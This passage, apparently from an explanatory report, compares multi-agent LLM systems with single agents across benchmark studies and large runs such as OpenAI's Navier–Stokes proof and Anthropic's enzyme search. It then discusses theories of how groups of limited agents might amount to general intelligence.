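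In the studies that compare groups with both one attempt and several attempts by a single agent, groups beat the single attempt in 123 cases. In 53 of those cases, the lead disappeared once the single agent could vote over several attempts, though most of these leads were small enough to be noise. Against repeated attempts or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average but were still ahead in about a quarter of the comparisons. The nine studies don't represent the whole field, since six of them are sceptical audits.

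Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that required linking several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of group, debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best kind of group 42.3%. Groups had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

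Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that summarising evidence cannot add information about the answer. Agents in a group work from one another's messages. If those messages contain only material that one agent could have read in full, an ideal single agent given all of it can do at least as well as the group.

Real agents are not ideal, however, and may lose track of what they have read. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a group working in sequence, but at 70% the group was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. So the theorem is consistent with the advantage of separate memories described in section 2, as long as one agent's memory is bad enough.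 The theorem does not apply to groups whose members can read things that no single agent may see, and the experiments did not involve tools.

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication could still raise accuracy if the agents hold different evidence, if an outside check such as a set of software tests can separate good changes from bad ones, or if the agents run on different models whose errors overlap less.

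Meeting the first of these conditions does not guarantee that a group will do better. In one of the *PACE* experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates, and each copy saw only part of the evidence. The evidence they all saw favoured the wrong candidate. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, while the debating group did so only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may share evidence more reliably, but a group benefits from divided knowledge only if its members tell each other what they know.

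### Which tasks gain and which lose

Question-answering tests leave out much of what agents do, such as searching, running code and reacting to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents and groups on six tests that involve such work, giving both the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

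They tested a single agent and four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their outputs, with no vote or check. In the second, an orchestrator directed workers. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth was a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers. For each test, the table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the best and worst groups.

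| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (no contact) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (no contact) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (no contact) |
| Computer administration by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (no contact) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (no contact) |
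| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (no contact) |

The percentages for groups are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks. On these tasks, one worker could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent with the same budget had to search one topic after another and used up its budget before it got far.

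The Minecraft tasks show the opposite. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. A single agent needed three turns. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget for the task. When each step depends on the one before, agents can't do the steps at the same time, so dividing the work just adds hand-overs.

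The average change across all the tests and groups was close to zero (−0.3%), which gives almost no guidance about a particular task. Each attempt was also limited to about 4,800 reasoning tokens, which leaves few for each agent when several share them. The bug-fixing and computer-administration tests used only 20 tasks each, so their individual results are quite noisy.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors spread through a group. They estimated that, compared with a single agent, agents that worked without contact with each other amplified errors 17.2 times, and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator checking each worker's output before combining it. These figures, derived from the tokens in the agents' records, estimate the extra work caused by failures between agents, not how much more often a group fails. Counted in failed tasks,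 the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Overall, agents without contact succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, groups with an orchestrator on 46.3%, and single agents on 46.6%. The agents without contact also did not vote, so their poor result is not evidence against voting.

They also found that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a test's tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score, because few errors remain to correct and coordination takes as much work as before. On the bug-fixing and administration tests, this rule predicted the result correctly for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test.

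The statistical support for the 45% threshold is weaker than it first appears. After the strictest corrections, groups still clearly do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but the term that represents the falling return is only suggestive. The figure also comes from 2025 models, and newer models score above it on many tasks. Developers keep giving agents harder tasks, however, so some tasks will probably always fall below the threshold.

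The finding comes from a statistical model that predicts success from the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting, or 41% with a different measure of ability. It is better at ranking arrangements, and picks the best one in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But those cases come from the same six tests as the data used to fit the model, and it predicts success rates much less well on a new kind of task.

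### How large a group should be

Even when a group helps, a small one may work best. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, but their instructions gave them different personalities and areas of expertise. They took turns over three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

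With large models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. Groups based on Qwen2.5-72B answered 60.78% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. In this experiment, Li and colleagues added filler to keep the conversation the same length for every group, because more agents write more text and the extra length might have explained the decline. Accuracy still rose and then fell, which suggests that problems with coordination caused the decline. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents only lowered accuracy.

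The sample is small, however. Each subject had 17 questions, which the groups answered three times, so the rise from 60.78% to 72.55% is only six more correct answers out of 51. The overall shape is more convincing than any one peak, because it appeared in several subjects and when agents debated through AutoGen, a widely used program for connecting agents. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and newer models may be able to use larger groups.

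Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with somewhat newer models on web research. Groups based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating groups did best with fewer agents, and groups with an orchestrator gained little from growing beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues argue that, with a fixed budget, agents in groups larger than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning.

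These limits apply to groups that share one budget and work on a single modest question. A developer with a bigger task can raise the budget along with the number of agents.

### When a bigger budget is worth it

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Its main test, ProgramBench, gives agents a program's documentation and a copy they can run, but they cannot read its code. The agents must write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests determine the score. All 200 tasks are long, and some involve rebuilding large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg.

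Groups of about five agents scored higher than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports more generally that groups working in parallel often don't achieve the expected speed-up and can take longer than one agent. In the coding experiments, an orchestrator that kept working while its workers ran saved time, but it sometimes acted on partial results or finished before the workers did.

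A group whose workers only explored the original program and planned, while the orchestrator wrote and tested the code, scored as well as one that used workers throughout, at half the cost. Exploration is easy to divide, because one worker can try out the program's options while another looks for unusual inputs. Writing code is harder to divide, and beyond four workers, extra programmers produced more separate files for the orchestrator to fit together. Extra testers beyond that number found little new.

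Planners can also run on cheap models. A strong orchestrator with planners running on the cheapest model in the family achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong group for 13.9% of the added cost. But programmers running on cheap models made the group perform worse than a single strong agent. The best use of workers also depended on the task. On a second test, where the agents received the program's outline in advance, workers helped most by writing code.

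Samway and colleagues measured how much the score rose for each extra dollar without matching budgets, so their results don't show whether one agent with three to seven times its usual budget would have caught up. The choice of model also matters. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where agents write code and a proof that it is correct, splitting the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but single agents that kept revising their own work did better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

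Tokens are not always the scarcest resource. *Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (2026) compared a group of agents with a single agent in a search for faster ways to solve equations from physics, such as those for the scattering of sound. The group included a critic that reviewed two drafts of each plan before it was run, which caught mistakes such as using a method on equations it does not suit. Both received the same feedback and the same number of repair attempts. Out of a budget of 240 candidate methods, the group completed 193 and the single agent completed 59.

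The group used more tokens for planning, and a single agent that reviewed its own drafts might have closed some of the gap. But testing a candidate takes far more computing time than discussing it. On the three-dimensional problems, the group needed 25 minutes of computation for each completed candidate, compared with 90 for the single agent, so the extra planning saved more computing time than it used.

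## What have the largest groups of agents achieved?

Most of the experiments in section 3 used thirty agents or fewer. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents run by OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The agents proved that it can, by showing that when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

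### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company started the effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It tried all the open prize problems and some easier problems. The agents ran on an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could message others in their group.

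The official problem has four versions. A and B are claims that flows always stay smooth, while C and D are claims that they can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to choose one answer in advance.

A much smaller group first solved one of the easier problems, which asked the same question about the Euler equations. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on the problem for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.

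The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of guidance. Keeping the groups apart at first probably made them less likely to all follow the same bad lead, and merging the findings later let each group use what the others had learned.

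The agents had a proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, the proof-checking language, and verifying it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents, or one message per 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work, although these figures leave out the tokens they read. The averages are rough because more than one group worked on the problem.

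Willison (2026) calculates that the about 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. An OpenAI researcher estimated the actual computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

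People steered the search but did not supply the mathematical argument. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved the agents after the Euler result and arranged for findings to pass between groups. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

The agents also built on published work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to construct a breakdown from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow. But the outside force was no longer smooth when they combined the layers, so their result did not meet the prize conditions. Quanta Magazine identifies fixing this as the remaining step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic managed a similar step for the Euler equations after most of a year's work with several AI models. Buckmaster has asked whether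 OpenAI's model learned from their drafts, which OpenAI calls unlikely but cannot rule out.

### The search for new enzymes

Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in biology. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents a single brief, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents could search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents opened new tasks as they went.

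The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total. The figure of 950 comes from a count of 949 agent sessions, so fewer agents may have run at any one time. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

One report described an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. An agent noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. Before writing its report, it counted them, looked for similar arrangements in known systems and checked earlier publications. Anthropic's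 scientists later found that the repeats are copied into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

A single agent made the crucial observation, so the group probably contributed mainly by covering more ground. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that standard programs sort the contents of these databases by features chosen in advance, and miss any oddity outside them. An expert reading the DNA might notice the oddity, but no expert can read that much. Hundreds of agents can read far more of it, which makes it more likely that at least one will notice.

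How much people guided the search is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its scientists with "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, doubts this. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had kept unpublished drafts and analyses of the same viral patterns in a private Claude account, and that he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings, because Mestre's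 work is unpublished.

If the agents ran unattended for 21.5 hours, people could have guided them only before or after the run. Before it, the scientists chose the family of enzymes. As Yoon and colleagues note, biologists already knew that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and RNA encoded nearby, so the brief directed the agents to a promising place. Afterwards, people reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory tests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that the paper's six authors include four senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London puts more weight on the agent's judgment about what mattered in the data. Both views fit the published account, in which experts chose where to look and an agent recognised something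 odd there.

### What single agents have done

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one agent given one prompt. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, which is too little for a group of 10,000 agents.

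The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress worth publishing on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. One result is that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. One of these, a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

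The proof about solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, so these agents had some access to one another's work. Agents can therefore pool their abilities without exchanging messages, by building on finished proofs as human mathematicians do.

OpenAI had released ten other results that summer. Each was on a problem where nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade, such as how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. This could mean the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as the cost of each. He also notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Even at $2,000 each, a solution cost less than a thousandth as much as the Navier–Stokes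 solution.

### How much did working together add?

| Work | Agents | Running time | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours | 130 billion |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | – |
| Enzyme search | 949 sessions | 21.5 hours | 216 million |
| Average October result | One, in almost all cases | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1 to 20 million |

None of these accounts includes the comparison section 3 recommends, with a single agent given the same model and budget, so it is unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes result came from pooling. The October results show that a single agent can solve very hard problems, so a large group's success on a problem is weak evidence that the problem needed a large group. But they don't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI chose what its largest group worked on and the problems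 differ too much in difficulty for a direct comparison.

The group did save time, because one agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. For a more practical comparison, OpenAI could give the problem to 10,000 agents that exchange no messages, and see whether any of them finds a proof. Each could write about 13 million tokens, the average per agent in the Navier–Stokes run, which is within the range for a single October result.

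If each attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 10,000 would succeed about 86% of the time, and the messages and merged findings would have added little. If the chance were 1 in a million, at least one would succeed only about 1% of the time, and the success would be mostly due to the messages and merged findings. Nobody has published an estimate of this chance.

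The successful group had received guidance drawn from other groups' findings, which is some evidence that sharing helped. But OpenAI could have given the Euler solution to a single agent. It took only about 100 agents to find that solution, so one of the most useful steps may have needed about 1% as many agents as the final group.

### Why proofs suit large groups

Lean can pick out a single correct proof among many failures, as section 2 described, so a large group of agents can succeed even if almost all its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would produce about two correct proofs, and nobody would have to read the failed ones.

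A less reliable verifier would make the same group nearly useless. If it accepted every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, it would accept about two correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so only about 2% of accepted answers would be right. Running more agents would not raise this percentage, because the verifier would accept more wrong answers along with more right ones.

In the Navier–Stokes run, the Lean check came after the agents had found a proof, so they must have judged the argument by other means while working on it. People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. For the zeta function result, the statement is nine lines long and the paper is 199 pages. But only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and within four days of the release OpenAI had withdrawn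 three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In the enzyme search, a second agent reviewed each task, but only people in a laboratory could test whether a candidate did anything. Ten times as many agents might have produced 190 reports instead of 19, but laboratory testing would not have been any faster. Large groups can still be useful in biology if they narrow an enormous search to a number of candidates that people can test.

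Many other tasks lack even a slow test. If 10,000 agents each wrote a recommendation on whether to invest in the bicycle maker from section 2, no program could pick the best one. The agents could vote, but copies of one model would share many of their errors. Otherwise someone would have to read the recommendations, which would take one person about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each.

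## Could a group of limited agents amount to general intelligence?

Solving a famous problem in mathematics falls far short of the standard for general intelligence in section 1, which is the ability to perform any task that people can routinely perform. The idea that limited parts could reach that standard together is older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the human mind as a huge collection of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. For example, a child building a tower of blocks understands what a tower is, though none of the agents involved does. One agent chooses where to start, another adds blocks, and another decides when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks calls on others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place.

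If Minsky was right, a system can be generally intelligent even if none of its parts are, but it doesn't follow that any large collection of parts would be. Evolution and years of learning fitted the parts of a child's mind to one another, whereas separately built AI agents have no such history. Anyone who expects general intelligence from a group of these agents has to explain what else would fit them to one another.

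### Services that develop new services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) answers this question for software with a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The model consists of services that perform bounded tasks, each of which begins with a request and ends with a result. A translation service, for example, takes in a text and returns it in another language. Translating well may require extensive knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, and the service may become better at it than any person, but translation remains its only task.

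No list of such services will cover every task, because people keep thinking of new tasks. Drexler therefore includes services that develop other services. Suppose an archive wants to transcribe parish registers from the 1740s, and no existing service can read the handwriting. One service asks the archivists what they need, and another proposes a design. Others collect sample pages, train a model, and test it on pages the archivists have already transcribed. After the model is released, another service gathers corrections and uses them to improve it. The new model can only read old registers, and none of the services that built it can read them.

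On this view, a system is generally intelligent if it can develop whatever ability a task requires. Drexler describes this capacity as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". He would be inclined to call a pool of AI resources general if together they could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, talk with people about their tasks, design spacecraft, and automate the development of the next generation of AI systems.

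One worry is that this just moves the general intelligence into the development services. Drexler divides development into smaller tasks too, such as interpreting requests, asking for clarification, suggesting implementations and testing the result. Most of these look about as bounded as translation. Suggesting an implementation for something nobody has automated before looks much less bounded, and it would be hard to call a service narrow if it could always do this.

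The pool is also slower to start on unfamiliar tasks. A person who has never seen a parish register can start puzzling out the names straight away, whereas the pool has to build a reader first. If that takes a month, even a pool that can acquire any ability won't have this one on the day someone asks for it.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Developers expand Drexler's pool deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite his model as a precedent, are more concerned with a network that nobody planned as a whole. They think general intelligence may appear there first, as agents pass tasks they can't do to agents that can. They worry less about systems that a developer assembles from modules, because the developer could build in safeguards along the way.

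Part of the argument is that agents have different gaps. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. The software around the model, called a scaffold, adds further differences. A scaffold that makes an agent look up precedents before every answer will help with legal research and get in the way of most other work. When a developer improves an agent for one field, it therefore tends to become a specialist. With enough specialists, one agent may be able to do what another can't.

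Tomašev and colleagues also expect that custom specialists may remain slightly cheaper than frontier models, the most capable ones available, even if frontier models become much cheaper. This price difference is a good reason to expect a network of specialists, but a poor one to expect the network to be general before any single model is. A specialist that a business uses to save money does nothing the expensive model couldn't have done. The network gains a new ability only where a specialist can do something that even the best models can't, or has access to something they lack.

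How dense the network becomes depends on the cost of connecting agents. If every pair needed its own custom link, 1,000 agents would need 499,500 links, but with a shared protocol each agent has to support only one standard. Handing over a job also has to save more than it costs. If a general model does a job for $1 and a specialist does it for 10 cents, passing it on saves money when the hand-over costs 5 cents, but not when it costs 95. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the spread of electricity and information technology. Businesses spent heavily on reorganising at first, which depressed measured productivity, and the large gains came later. The network of agents could likewise stay sparse for years and then fill in quickly.

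General intelligence might then arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose a task takes ten hand-overs, and the orchestrator picks a suitable agent 90% of the time. All ten hand-overs go to suitable agents about 35% of the time. If the orchestrator improves to 99%, that rises to about 90%, so most of these tasks now succeed even though the agents haven't changed. Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork could emerge without a central orchestrator, from agents dealing directly with one another.

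However the agents are arranged, something has to break up an unfamiliar task, recognise which skill is missing and judge the result. An orchestrator that could do this for every task would already be close to general, and the group would be a general agent with many tools. But managers regularly direct specialists whose work they couldn't do themselves. An orchestrator probably needs to know very little if a program can check the answer, but a lot if only an expert can tell good work from bad.

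The study of Colombian law in section 3 is a small example of the difficulty, because the majority vote often missed a right answer that at least one model had given. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is weak evidence that the models had complementary knowledge. If each question had four options, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

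### A company or a market

Agents that pool their abilities may come to resemble a company or a market. A company can be a group agent, a group organised well enough that people can describe it as having its own beliefs and aims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit develop this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). One puzzle they discuss shows why the organisation matters. Suppose three AI agents must advise whether to invest in the bicycle maker from section 2. They agree that investing makes sense only if sales will grow and the share price is fair.

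| | Will sales grow? | Is the price fair? | Invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. The group holds that sales will grow and that the price is fair, but still advises against investing. It can fix this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third from them. It then advises investing, although two of its three members would not. Predicting the group's advice requires knowing its voting rule as well as its members' opinions, which is one sense in which the group has a view of its own.

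A market has no rule for keeping views consistent. Each agent acts on its own information and for its own principal, and prices direct work to those who can do it cheaply. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to financial markets, which may have capacities that no single participant has. No agent needs to hold the overall aim, and there may not be one. Drexler points out that a system of rational agents need not pursue any consistent goal. For example, three agents can each rank options A, B and C consistently while majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

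Whether the group works like a company or a market affects what it would mean for it to be general. If a company accepts a request and keeps failing, the customer can conclude that it lacks the ability. A market does only what somebody pays for, so if no agent transcribes the parish registers, the agents may lack the skill or the archive may have offered too little. Tomašev and colleagues describe general intelligence of this kind as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. They think agents may well form both companies and markets.

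### When the members are already general

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), one of which is a group of agents that are each already general. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, which is looser than the definition in section 1 because it allows gaps. To count as ASI, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

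A group like this is general from the start because each member is, and grouping them adds scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts both added hardware and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. After ten more years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, though they may prefer to use some of that compute for larger models.

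Copies can also exchange far more information than people can. Large human organisations need layers of managers because no executive can talk to everybody, but an AI executive could in principle consult every worker directly. Genewein and colleagues ask which circumstances will lead to central direction and which to markets, and how people could influence the outcome. They do not conclude that central direction will beat markets.

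Running more copies of a model does not speed up every job. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster. According to Genewein and colleagues, collective intelligence in human organisations seems to depend on parallel work and on the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of a model can easily work in parallel, but their specialisation is often superficial today because developers give the same general model different instructions. The efficiency gains often come from parallel work. Whether identical models can achieve more than these gains together is an open question.

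The gains from specialisation might compound. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the right textbooks. Specialised agents may likewise need less computation for their work, and the group can use the freed computation to run more agents with narrower specialities, which may free up still more. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against this becoming a major source of progress.

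They also suggest that a group might go further than any of its members if single models stall near human level. Models might stall there partly because they learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. It isn't obvious that a million copies would have either, since they would all lack the same concepts. The copies would at least need a way to run experiments and learn from the results.

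### The case for a single model

A developer who wants a system with two skills can train one model in both, or connect two models with one skill each. Training one model adjusts all its parts towards the same objective, and the parts can exchange information in whatever form works best, whereas separate agents usually exchange text. For example, a good doctor who notices a patient hesitate will change the next question at once. If one agent watched the patient's face and another asked the questions, the first would have to describe every hesitation in words or guess which ones mattered.

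Groups are also harder to train. When a group fails, its developer has to work out which agent to correct. An agent that begins to learn a useful skill may disrupt the others at first, so the group's score falls and the training discourages the skill.

The group's main advantage is that it can reorganise itself. Some of its ability depends on how its agents are arranged, such as who sees which documents and who checks whose work. An orchestrator can add a verifier in seconds and remove it if the results get worse. A trained model's internal parts fit together much more tightly, which makes them efficient but hard to rearrange. A single model should therefore do better when a task needs closely integrated skills, and a group should do better when nobody knows the best way to organise the work in advance. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI made good use of this flexibility by moving agents between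 problems, although people decided on the moves.

A more capable model may also make the specialists unnecessary. Suppose a company spends a year connecting an agent that reads tables well to one that reads charts well, and then a new model does both. The company may keep the old arrangement because it is cheap, but the group no longer has an ability that a single agent lacks. A group of specialists can become general first only if it covers all the missing abilities before a new model does.

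The agents' gaps also have to differ. If ten agents each lacked a random tenth of all skills, the chance that all ten lacked a particular one would be one in ten billion. But if they all lacked the same tenth, the group would lack it too. Section 3 described evidence that language models share errors, and share more of them as they become more accurate. So their remaining gaps may overlap more as they improve. Gaps in access don't depend on ability alone, because even a perfect model can't read a hospital's records without permission.

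### How the two cases have fared

Drexler expected that services such as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security would, or readily could, run on largely separate systems. A month after he published this, OpenAI released its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. By 2026, a single model could translate, prove theorems and find security flaws, so his expectation was mostly wrong at the level of models.

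It did better on products. Companies still sell legal assistants and coding assistants, but they often build them by giving a general model particular instructions, tools or extra training. Drexler also expected AI to automate more and more of AI development without any system having to rewrite itself, and the heavy use of agents by OpenAI's researchers fits this well.

The patchwork hypothesis is only a year old, but some of its premises are already out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues doubted that a single agent would soon be general, partly because agents could not finish long tasks. They put the time horizon of most models on software tasks below three hours. The best models have since reached about a working week. Single agents produced almost all of OpenAI's October results in mathematics, and OpenAI's announcement that AGI had likely begun was about a single model.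 Kim and colleagues' finding that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent does well enough also favors single agents.

Connecting agents has become easier, as the hypothesis predicted. A neutral organization now hosts the main protocols, and Google sells groups of agents as a product feature. But the largest groups have mostly been copies of one strong model working in parallel, so they look more like the groups that Genewein and colleagues describe than like a patchwork of complementary specialists.

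So far, better models have closed more gaps than better networks have. It is still unclear whether a single model or a network will be general first in the sense used here, because nobody has shown that either can do everything people routinely do. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that human-level AGI still needs further ingredients, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). If every model lacks this ability, connecting them may help only a little, for example by letting them share notes.

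A direct test would be to give a mixed group, with the same total budget, tasks that every leading model fails alone, such as the Epoch AI tasks in section 1. If the group regularly succeeded, that would be much better evidence for a patchwork than another large run with copies.

### When the group hires people

Some routine human tasks need hands, a signature or a face-to-face meeting, and a group of agents can pay people to do them. If all such help counted, general intelligence would be trivial to achieve, because a program that forwarded every request to a capable person would qualify. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, but they still count the combined system of agents and people as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents hire people only for narrow, specialised or physical tasks and are solely responsible for setting the objectives and coordinating the work.

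Companies are a reasonable comparison, since a publisher that pays a printer can still publish books. Agents that report on the bicycle maker might similarly pay a photographer to count the lorries leaving its factory. The photographer doesn't need to know what the count is for, and the agents could easily hire a different one. But suppose they also pay an analyst to read the draft, and rewrite whatever the analyst finds implausible. Much of the judgment in the report is then the analyst's, even though the analyst may work for an hour and the photographer for a week. Hours and payments are therefore a misleading measure of how much the agents rely on people. A better test is whether the result is still as good when each person knows only their own narrow task.

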